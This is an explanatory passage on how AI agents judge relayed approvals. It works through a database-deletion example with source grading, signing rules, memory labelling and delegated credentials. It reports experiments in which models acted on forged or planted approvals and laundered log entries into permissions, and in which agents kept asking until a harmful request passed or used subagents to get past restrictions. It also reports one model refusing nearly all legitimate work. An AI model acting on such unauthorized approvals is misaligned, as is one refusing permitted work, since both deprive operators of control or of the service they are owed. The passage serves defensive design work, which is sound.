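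Under this rule, none of the ticket, the log entry, or a note the agent wrote to itself could authorize the deletion. The rule determines which instructions a model should follow, so it need not stop the model from treating a log entry as evidence of what the operator said. In the 2025 version, a later instruction also replaces an earlier one from the same level, so if the user approves the deletion on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, the withdrawal counts.

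The application, not the model, labels each message, so the rule depends on the application doing so correctly. OpenAI described the "user" label as covering input from users and as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A developer might therefore pass the planning agent's handoff to the deleting agent as an ordinary user message. An approval relayed in that message would have the same authority as one the user typed, unless the developer marked the text as quoted or untrusted.

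OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older version and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the limit on tools and other agents probably still applies. The new version adds that a model should not use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction. For example, an agent that may not delete the database should not ask a subagent to do it.

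Another new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, concerns users who might change their minds on reflection. The model can help them think, but should not treat its prediction of what they will choose as "a decision the user has already made". Similarly, an agent may be 97% sure that the operator would approve the deletion, and may even be right, but the operator has not yet approved it.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Such context could help an agent work out which database "the old customer database" means. Using it as a source of approval would be risky, because agents' memories often don't preserve who said what.

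OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour, which the company's models don't always follow. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec is the constitution it wrote for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the latest update may have widened the difference. This contrast is about how the two companies explain good behaviour to a model, and does not show that they want relayed approvals treated differently. When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approvals with invalid proof, both models almost never tried to act on them.

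### When several parties together can approve an action

One objection to a strict ceiling is that organisations often let agreement authorize actions. Two directors may have to sign a large cheque, and a committee can approve by majority what no member could approve alone. If three trusted managers all say that the database can be deleted, it may seem unreasonable for the agent to insist that it has no approval.

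These arrangements work because the organisation decided beforehand that agreement among particular people would be enough. Two directors can sign the cheque because the company's rules give that power to any two directors, while two accountants cannot, however strongly they agree. If the company has a rule that any two of the three managers may approve a deletion, the agent has an approval once two of them give it. Without such a rule, the agent has only the managers' opinions, even if all three agree.

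Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe how software can enforce a two-of-three rule. The company names three signers, each with a separate digital key. An agent that wants to act must send the tool a proof containing their signatures. The tool carries out the action only if the proof passes these checks:

- The signatures are genuine and come from at least two of the three signers. Several signatures from one signer count once.
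- The signers signed for this action, on this object, within this scope.
- The proof is still within its time limit.

Together these checks provide much of what an agent needs to know about entitlement and coverage. Repetition does not affect them, since the tool counts one signer even if a hundred agents forward the same manager's signature.

Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of a signing rule by the smallest number of signers an attacker would have to control to get a false claim accepted. That number is one for a single signer, and two for both a two-of-three rule and a rule that requires two particular people. The last two rules still differ in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 5% chance of controlling each signer's key, each signer is available 90% of the time, and all these chances are independent.

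| Rule | Chance that an intruder controls enough keys | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| One named signer | 5% | 90% |
| Two named signers, both required | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two of three signers | 0.7% | 97% |

The two-of-three rule is almost three times as risky as requiring two named people, but work waits much less often for someone on holiday. Both are far safer than a single signer, provided the keys are independent. If all three keys are on one server that an intruder has a 5% chance of entering, the risk is 5% under every rule in the table.

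The calculation by Zhu and colleagues also assumes that honest signers do not sign false claims without grounds. Circular reporting can break this assumption even without an intruder. Suppose two managers are each asked to sign a statement that the old database has a complete backup. Both find the same mistaken message in the shared channel and sign. The proof is valid because both signatures are genuine and both managers are entitled to sign, but there is no backup. A signing rule therefore works best when the signers are deciding something within their power. When they are vouching for a fact, somebody still has to ask how each of them knows it.

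### How four models treated signed and unsigned approvals

Zhu and colleagues tested these ideas in October 2026 on simulated tasks such as paying an expense claim. Each task had one version in which the claim was true and one in which it was false, but the models saw the same text in both and could not tell them apart. They could request the action, take a safer step such as asking for verification, or do nothing.

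In one experiment, the researchers gave each model 240 false claims with invalid proofs.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column follows from the design, because the researchers built the tool to reject every invalid proof. The result still shows that a company can use a model with poor judgment here without carrying out the model's unauthorized requests, as long as the model cannot bypass the tool. After 257 of the refusals, the researchers showed the model the claim's true state, and each time it chose a safer step.

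The checking tool cannot detect a false claim that has enough genuine signatures. In a test with Llama, the tool acted on no false claims when an attacker controlled too few signers, and on every false claim when the attacker controlled enough. This result confirms how the tool works but provides little evidence about models in general. The test used only Llama, the one model that behaved as the researchers required in a pilot.

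Another experiment varied the signing rule and the number of compromised signers. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 5 requested an action based on a false claim.

| Rule | No signer compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Two required signers | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Any two of three | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Claude never requested the action when the compromised signers were too few to produce a valid proof. Nemotron requested it in 40–63% of such cases, so a company cannot rely on a signing rule to restrain a model unless a tool enforces the rule.

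Claude's 3% under the two-of-three rule is less impressive than it looks, because Claude refused almost everything under that rule. It requested the action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true, so a company using it this way would have got hardly any legitimate work done. Zhu and colleagues call this a possible drawback of the rule. The rule may not be the whole cause, because Llama completed every legitimate task under a two-of-three rule in its own test. Claude may have had trouble applying the more complicated rule, or may have been cautious.

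The researchers also tested whether models respond to signs of authority that don't amount to an approval. They added a verified identity to some claims, but the person identified had no power to approve the action. Llama requested the action for 98% of false claims with or without the identity. When the identity details were out of date or outside their scope, it still did so for 47%. Claude requested nothing in this test, whether the claims were true or false. Nemotron's requests fell from 50% to zero with a verified identity but rose to 83% with irrelevant details in a similar format, so it's hard to know what it was responding to.

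In a separate experiment, the researchers combined a verified identity with delegated authority to approve. Claude's and Nemotron's requests rose by 33 to 42 percentage points on false claims and by similar amounts on true ones. Acting on delegated authority is reasonable, but it doesn't help a model detect a false claim.

### Louck's rule for what an agent remembers

An agent may act on information weeks after storing it, when it no longer has the original message. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a rule for this situation, much like a trust ceiling. Software labels each piece of information when it arrives, according to the channel it came through and regardless of its content.

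| Where the information came from | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|
| An outside source, such as a web page | Mention it along with its source, but not act on it |
| The agent's own notes | Use it as information |
| The user or a trusted tool | Act on it |

Anything the agent derives from an outside source keeps the lowest label, even if the agent rewrites it or a trusted tool repeats it. If the software treated the shared channel as an outside source, the channel message would get this label, and the handoff, ticket, reply and log entry would inherit it.

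When important details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, come from an outside source, the agent may act only if at least two independent trusted principals support those details or the user gives a fresh approval for that particular action. The approval works once and specifies the tool, the details, the amount and the time. The agent has to ask again if any of these change before it acts.

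Louck uses "principal" more broadly than usual, to include registries and tools. For example, an internal registry and a confirmation from a bank count as two independent principals. They could establish that an account number belongs to a supplier, but not that anybody wants to pay the supplier. Similarly, two company registries could confirm that the database "customers_old" is the one the company has replaced, but the decision to delete it would still belong to the operator. Independent support, one half of the rule, can therefore establish the facts an action depends on, and a fresh approval, the other half, can authorize the action. Support from two parties can replace the approval only if they have the power to give it.

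Louck tested the rule with eight models. Without a defence, planted information caused a harmful action in 84% of direct attempts and 68% of attempts that disguised its origin. With the rule, no attempt succeeded. The agents still carried out every legitimate action that had support from two independent principals, but all other legitimate actions required a one-time confirmation from the user.

The option of relying on two principals mattered more for usefulness than for safety. When Louck removed it, planted information still caused no harmful actions, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 96% to 77%. Raising the number of principals required also means more confirmations from the user, because an action with two independent supporters goes ahead under the original rule but needs the user's confirmation under a rule that requires three.

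Louck also used a computer to check a small model of the system with three stored items, and found no violation in any of its 3,270 possible states. Both this result and the perfect score in the tests depend on the software labelling each channel correctly and on the trusted principals being independent. Two registries that copy their entries from one spreadsheet would count as two principals even though their information comes from a single source.

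The rule also does little about old approvals. It restricts information from outside sources, but information from the user keeps its authority. A genuine approval that the operator gave in March could therefore still permit a deletion in December, unless the system also checks whether the approval has expired.

### Where the comparison with intelligence work fails

Intelligence methods suit the question of whether somebody gave an approval, because that is a question of fact. They help little in deciding whether that person was entitled to give it. A report that a sergeant ordered the destruction of a bridge may deserve an A1 even if the sergeant had no authority to give the order, because the two grades cover only the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information.

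Analysts and agents also differ in whom they can ask. The CIA could not question Curveball before the war, and an analyst who can ask may expose a source by doing so. An agent can often message the operator, which may take a few minutes of the operator's time. The main difficulty is making sure the reply comes from the operator, because if the agent asks in the same shared channel, whoever wrote the first message could answer.

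An agent can also often ignore the history of a relayed approval by asking the operator for a new one. If the operator says yes, the approval exists from that moment, and the agent no longer needs to know who wrote the channel message or how many of its four reports were copies. An analyst has to reconstruct what happened, because confirming the reports of Iraq's mobile weapons factories could not have made the factories exist.

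Uncertainty about facts also has different consequences from uncertainty about permission. An analyst who cannot settle a question still has to give a best estimate, because the government may need to act and a lack of reports does not show that a weapon doesn't exist. Permission usually has a sensible default. If nobody entitled to approve the deletion has done so, the agent doesn't have permission, and it doesn't have to estimate the probability that somebody would have agreed.

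Intelligence services follow the same principle when they need permission. An agency that wants to pass on a report under originator control has to ask the agency that issued it, even if all its own officers are sure that the originator would agree.

When the agent can't reach the operator, its position is more like an analyst's, because it has to judge from relayed reports how likely it is that the operator approved. But unlike a government that must decide before the ship sails, the agent can usually leave the old database running until the operator replies. The company pays for another night of storage but avoids the risk of losing customer records through a mistaken deletion.

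## Checking an approval that arrives by several routes

An agent that finds several reports of one approval has to work out how much evidence they provide and whether they give it permission to act. The procedure below combines source grading, tracing and probability with permission checks from computer security. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. State the exact action, including its object, its time limit and any effects that nobody can undo.
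2. Trace each message as far back as the records allow, and group messages that share an origin. Treat unknown origins as possibly shared.
3. Grade the source and the claim separately.
4. Check whether the person who approved was entitled to, whether the approval covers this action, and whether it still stands.
5. Act, take a reversible step, ask the principal or decline.

More messages cannot make up for an approval that came from the wrong person, covers a different action or has expired.

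Designers should leave as little of this checking as possible to the language model. Ordinary code can copy identifiers, count origins and compare dates, while a model may be needed to interpret wording such as "the old customer database". *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a design in which code outside the model classifies each proposed action as authorized, needing approval or denied. That code also rechecks permissions at every handoff, and an agent may not get around a denial by using another tool or agent.

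### The database example, step by step

The deleting agent first states its task precisely: permanently delete the database "customers_old" from the production server tonight. The message in the shared channel is already a problem because it names neither the database nor the server.

The agent then traces the handoff, the ticket, the second subagent's reply and the log entry to that one message. It must not treat its own notes or log as a new origin. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* reports an experiment in which researchers added agents' action logs to the history a model used to update its record of permissions. The model created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had neutral content.

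Suppose that the planning agent has usually relayed instructions accurately and that the second subagent has no track record. The table grades the messages using the letters and numbers of the Admiralty Code.

| Message | Relay's reliability | How the relay knew | Grade for the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | B | Read the channel message | F6 |
| Ticket | B | Read the channel message | F6 |
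| Second subagent's reply | F | Read the ticket | F6 |
| Log entry | F | Copied the reply | F6 |

All four messages get an F in the last column because they all come from the unknown writer in the channel. They get a 6 because the agent has no independent evidence of what the operator decided. The planning agent's B means only that it probably copied the message correctly. The log also contains a separate claim that somebody confirmed the approval. That claim gets a 5 because the records show that nobody asked the operator.

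The checks on entitlement, scope and date also fail, because the agent doesn't know who wrote the message, which database the writer meant, or whether anything has changed since. It should check the original records again just before an irreversible action, because even a recently corrected summary can be wrong. In a small test in the same study, models kept a running record of purchasing permissions and rebuilt it from the full history every three updates. Agents took 2.5% of the unauthorized actions when the last rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the last rebuild.

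The deleting agent therefore has four choices.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | An entitled person has approved this exact action, and the evidence is strong enough | A mistake may be permanent |
| Take a reversible step | The agent already has permission for the step and can undo it | The job stays unfinished |
| Ask the principal | The answer could change what the agent does | The work waits, and the question takes up somebody's attention |
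| Decline | An entitled person has refused or withdrawn approval, or nobody can give it in time | Legitimate work may go undone |

Here the agent should ask the operator and leave the data intact. While it waits, it can make the database read-only if its standing instructions allow that.

### Why deletion needs a probability above 0.95

Suppose a wrongful deletion costs 20 times as much as a rightful one brings in benefit. If a rightful deletion is worth 1 and the probability of a valid approval is p, the expected benefit of deleting is:

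p − 20(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 20/21, or about 0.952. More generally, if the harm from a mistake is c times the benefit, the threshold is c/(c + 1).

| How the agent counts the four messages | Probability of approval | Expected benefit of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| As four independent messages | 0.97 | +0.29 |
| As one origin | 0.31 | −13.5 |

An agent that counts the copies as independent passes the test and expects a small gain, but its actual expected loss is 13.5 times the benefit of a rightful deletion.

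The choice of 20 hardly affects the result. Counting the copies as independent would justify deletion whenever the harm from a mistake is less than about 28 times the benefit, while counting them as one origin would justify it only when the harm is less than half the benefit.

The threshold applies to the probability that the whole approval is valid, not just that somebody gave it. If the agent were 97% sure that the operator gave the approval but saw a 10% chance that the operator meant a test copy, the probability would be 0.87, which is too low. The threshold is for deciding whether an apparently valid approval is good enough to act on, and passing it doesn't create permission.

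Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that the required confidence should depend mainly on whether an action is reversible, because that determines whether a mistake can be remedied. This is a useful starting point, but the size of the potential harm matters too. Deleting an empty temporary file is irreversible but almost harmless, while shutting down a hospital's records could be disastrous even if the shutdown is reversible. A cost ratio can reflect both reversibility and the size of the harm, if designers can estimate it.

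Bhatia and Neuman also doubt that anyone can calibrate a threshold for what a user wants, because nobody can observe the user's intention directly and later feedback mostly measures what the user will tolerate. Approvals are somewhat easier to calibrate, because a designer can check a sample of relayed approvals with the operators and count how many were genuine. It is harder to establish afterwards which database an operator meant, particularly if the deletion went badly and the operator wishes they hadn't approved it.

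### When asking is better than acting

The same arithmetic shows when to ask. Suppose asking has a drawback, in delay and the operator's time, equal to 5% of the benefit of a rightful deletion. Suppose the operator also always answers correctly, so the deletion goes ahead only if it has approval. If the probability that it has approval is 0.31, asking is worth 0.31 − 0.05 = 0.26. Asking is the best option, because declining is worth nothing and deleting loses 13.5.

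Asking is better than deleting until the agent is 99.75% sure, so even the agent that counted four copies as independent and arrived at 97% should have asked. Asking protects the company from that mistake even if the agent doesn't notice it.

This depends on the operator reading the question. If the operator approves 30% of requests without reading them, asking has an expected loss of 3.9, and leaving the old database running would be better. With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if the operator approves fewer than about 2% of requests without reading them.

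### When the lineage is missing

An agent often can't trace every message to its origin. Bara recommends combining reports cautiously when their dependence is unknown, but the agent may not need an exact probability that the approval is real. It can calculate the lowest probability by assuming that all the untraced messages share an origin, and the highest by assuming that they are all independent. If both are on the same side of the threshold for acting, further tracing would not change the decision.

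In the database example, the range before any tracing is 0.31 to 0.97. The threshold for deletion, 0.952, falls within that range, so lineage matters. If the agent learns that the second subagent's reply came from the ticket and that the log entry came from that reply, at most two origins remain, and the range narrows to 0.31 to 0.64. The agent can then stop tracing, because even 0.64 is below the threshold.

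The upper figure may itself need a discount, because, as Bara points out, records cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded.

Reconstructing a lost connection is also uncertain. Jiao and colleagues suggest using explicit links and quotations to find copies, publication dates to work out who copied whom, and similar wording when no link remains. They warn that any of these signals can be missing or wrong. An agent should record a connection inferred this way as a guess, so the next agent doesn't mistake it for a traced link.

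*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a formal proof that one unverifiable agent in a chain makes checks on all later agents unreliable. Later agents can record their own steps perfectly and still not know whether the approval was genuine when it reached them. A fresh approval from the principal bypasses the unverifiable agent.

A confidence score cannot replace a record of where an approval came from. Suppose a contractor's agent reports that an approval is "95% certain" but cannot share the conversation that the score is based on. Bhatia and Neuman argue that such a bare score can be worse than no score if the recipient trusts it, because it looks like something the recipient could check. They recommend that the receiving agent ignore the score and judge for itself unless the sender can summarize the evidence. They do not know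 whether such a summary can be informative enough without revealing private data.

### Three variations on the example

Suppose an employee who has not seen the channel separately reports hearing the operator approve the deletion. If this report is as strong as the channel message and independent of it, the probability rises to 0.64, and deleting would still have an expected loss of 6.6. The agent would need four independent messages of this strength to pass the test, since three would give 0.88 and four would give 0.97. It would gain more by asking the employee for details, such as which database the operator named and when.

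Suppose the operator answers the agent directly through a channel that only the operator controls: "Delete customers_old from the production server before midnight." The operator is entitled to approve the deletion, and the answer is current and covers the action. The four earlier messages no longer matter, and the agent should delete the database. Asking again would delay the work for almost no gain in safety.

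The channel has to be very reliable for this to work. Starting from a probability of 0.10, the agent needs evidence that is at least 180 times as likely if the job was approved as if it was not. If approval messages arrive for 90% of approved jobs, they must arrive for at most 0.5% of unapproved jobs. A chat channel where any employee or agent can post may not meet that standard.

In the last variation, the agent would make the database read-only overnight instead of deleting it. Suppose the harm from a mistake would be a quarter of the benefit. The threshold is then 0.2. Tracing is unnecessary because even the lowest estimate, 0.31 for a single origin, exceeds it. The agent still needs standing permission for this kind of step.

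The agent should also check that the step is harmless. If a forgotten shop page still writes orders to the old database, making the database read-only could lose a night's orders, and restoring the setting in the morning would not bring them back.

### Asking through a channel the relays do not control

An answer in the shared channel would not verify the approval, because whoever wrote the first message could also write the answer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a real case in which two agents rightly distrusted an email, then tried to verify the owner by asking a chat account that might also have been compromised.

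They propose that, to protect against a compromised agent, an approval must be one the agent cannot produce itself and must specify the exact action that follows. European payment rules similarly require the code authorizing an online payment to be linked to the payment's amount and recipient, so that nobody can use the code for a different payment.

For the database, a separate program could hold the actual deletion command and send the operator's phone a description naming the database, the server and the time limit. After the operator approved with a key stored on the phone, the program would run the held command once. Neither the planning agent nor the deleting agent would write the description or relay the operator's answer, and neither could change the command once the program held it.

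*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the approval covers one action and works only once. Before acting, the receiving service checks that the agent's credential is current and permits the action, that the request is new, and that any required human approval is attached.

An approver's decision depends heavily on who writes the description of the request. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. When the models saw only the requesting agent's description, they refused 30% of harmful requests. When software produced the description from the command, they refused 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none, mostly because placeholder text in the test looked suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

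These results come from language models, not people. In simulations of an approver who trusts whatever the agent writes, the accurate description gave no protection when the agent's explanation appeared beside it. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 54% to 5%. It would therefore be safer to leave the deleting agent's reasons out of the message to the operator, or at least mark them clearly as unverified.

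The simulations showed no measurable benefit from using a phone instead of a trusted window on the agent's computer. But they did not include an intruder who had taken over that computer's display, and protecting against such an intruder is the main reason to use a separate device.

### Delegated credentials and their gaps

A team of agents would save the operator little work if the operator had to answer a question about every step. The operator could instead give the planning agent a delegated credential, a digital token that shows what its holder may do on somebody else's behalf. This credential could permit the planning agent to retire three named databases this week. The planning agent could then give the deleting agent a narrower credential, for one database tonight. The database software would check that credential before running the command, so permission would not depend on the handoff,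 ticket, reply or log entry.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets out eight requirements for such a system. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker may fully control what a language model writes, and ask whether the agent could still exceed its authority. The table applies the requirements to the database and gives the paper's assessment of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

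| Requirement | Effect in the database example | Coverage in MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority leads back to a person | The credential traces to the operator | Partial |
| Each delegation can only narrow it | The planning agent cannot add a fourth database | None |
| The credential works only for its holder | The second subagent cannot use the deleting agent's credential | Partial |
| It expires quickly | Permission ends tonight | Full |
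| Keys change automatically | A key stolen last year no longer works | Partial |
| Withdrawal takes effect promptly | The database software learns that the operator has changed course | Partial |
| A tamper-evident log records every use | An investigator can see who delegated what | None |
| Software outside the model enforces the limits | Persuading the agent is not enough to delete the data | Partial |

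LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. Their makers leave these controls to developers and don't claim to provide them. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specifications. They also examined nine existing standards and technologies and found that each covered only some of the requirements.

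They then built a small program called a broker that issues credentials and checks every tool call. In a test, it rejected all 200,000 forged credentials. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent had access to an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed along one broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the delay is no reason to omit the checks.

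The broker still accepted a stolen credential when the thief could also present the identity of the agent that owned it, so the system is only as secure as its method of identifying agents. The tests used scripted actions without a live language model. The two researchers have not released the code, and both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The findings about missing features are easier for others to check than the broker's results.

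A valid credential also leaves some questions open. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that every cryptographic check can still pass after somebody else has taken control of an agent. According to *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a credential records permission at the time of issue, and does not necessarily show what the agent later produced or whether every step in the delegation was authorized. If the operator issues a credential for the wrong database, the system will enforce that credential as issued.

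One remedy is to keep the database password away from the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a custodian holds the password, checks the permission and carries out the matching operation itself. It also describes VERA, which lets an agent keep its access after a withdrawal as long as another independent authorization remains valid. Circular reporting could matter here because two authorizations may both derive from one approval. If the operator has withdrawn that approval, both should end.

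### Delay, repeated questions and absent operators

Stopping is not always safe. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, so a security monitor ends the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit without having had a chance to weigh the two losses.

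The database agent could cause similar harm by declining to continue halfway through. If it has already disconnected the old database from the company's invoicing program, waiting overnight for the operator may leave customers without invoices. Before the first step, it should check the approval for the whole sequence and find out how to undo each step. If it has to stop later, it should briefly tell the operator which steps it has finished, which it has reversed, which are still waiting and which nobody can undo.

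Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the instructions for undoing an action to the credential that permits it, so that an agent that never saw the original plan still receives them. They also warn that developers might let agents guess more often if actions are easy to undo. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in systems of agents.

The operator may be unavailable, so the company should decide in advance who can answer instead and what happens if nobody does. For most deletions, the sensible default is to keep the data. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends saving the state of the job when it stops for approval, and testing that it resumes correctly after both an approval and a refusal. If the answer takes several days, the agent should repeat the checks on scope and date, because the database may have changed.

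Asking the operator too often creates a different risk. Research has found that people often ignore computer security warnings, and Bhatia and Neuman expect users to start approving agents' requests automatically. Circular reporting can make this worse, because four agents that read the same unverified approval might each ask the operator about it. Software should combine questions about the same action into one and send the answer to every agent that needs it.

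Kodathala and colleagues also limit how many requests can be waiting for approval and block an agent after three refusals. In their simulations, an agent that kept asking always got a harmful request approved eventually if there were no limits, and 45–60% of the time if there were. These figures depend on assumptions about how often an approver overlooks a suspicious detail, but they suggest that limits alone are not enough.

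Letting one approval cover similar future actions reduces the number of questions, but makes each answer matter more. In one simulated case, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 20% to zero when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one careless approval also covered later actions. It suits routine work, such as deleting temporary files, better than it suits deleting customer records.

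### Testing a deployed system

A test of the procedure should vary the number of origins separately from the number of messages. Experiments by Bara and by Jiao and colleagues suggest how to do this for approvals. The company could always give an agent four messages in the same neutral style and vary only whether they come from one, two, three or four origins. With the figures in the database example, the agent's estimate should rise from 0.31 to 0.64, 0.88 and 0.97. In a second test, the company could keep one origin and raise the number of messages from one to 32, and the estimate should stay at 0.31.

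The test should record these estimates as well as the agent's decisions, because an agent can notice a shared origin without changing its verdict.

Some tests should also hide the origins. Jiao and colleagues showed the models every citation link, so their results don't cover missing links. The company could remove the identifiers from some messages and check that the agent treats those messages as possible copies.

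Other tests should keep the messages the same and change one fact about the approval, such as its date, the database it names or the role of the person who gave it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* uses pairs of requests like this, one authorized and one not. An agent that always refuses or always accepts then gets half of the cases wrong.

Requests should be counted separately from completed actions. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested AI payment agents with and without software that checked each payment before it went through. In one setup, the models requested a payment in 79% of runs. Counting every request as a failure would have been misleading, because the rules allowed documented payments to an approved recipient.

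Uchibeke recorded whether the model requested a payment, whether the check allowed it, whether it went through, whether the recipient was on the approved list, and whether the payment broke the rules. Across the three setups that allowed payments only to certain recipients, the models alone made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, there were none in 69,297 runs, and more than 25,000 payments still went through, so the check was not simply blocking everything. However, Uchibeke both developed and tested the check.

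For the database, the company should likewise count the agent's requests to delete, the requests the check allows, the deletions that happen and the deletions that lack valid approval. It should also count the genuine approvals that the system refuses.

Checking every source can block many legitimate actions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* tested a filter that kept a permission only if everyone cited for it was entitled to grant it. The filter reduced unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3% of unauthorized requests, but it also reduced legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2% of authorized requests, partly because it removed valid permissions whose records also cited a colleague who was not entitled to grant them.

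Such a filter is worthwhile only if unauthorized requests are common enough. Suppose again that a wrongful action does 20 times as much harm as a rightful one does good, and that refused work brings no benefit. The filter would then be worth using only if there were fewer than about eight legitimate requests for each unauthorized one. A company whose agents receive a hundred legitimate requests for each unauthorized one would do better to send doubtful cases to a person than to refuse them.

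The number of separate situations in a test also matters more than the number of runs. By a common rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. Uchibeke's 69,297 runs came from only 790 conversations, because the same attempts went to many models, so the cautious limit is 3/790, or 0.38%. A company that ran 1,000 deletion tests based on 50 situations and saw no wrongful deletion could claim a limit of about 6%. Claiming 0.3% would count repeated runs as independent, which is the same mistake the tests are meant to detect.
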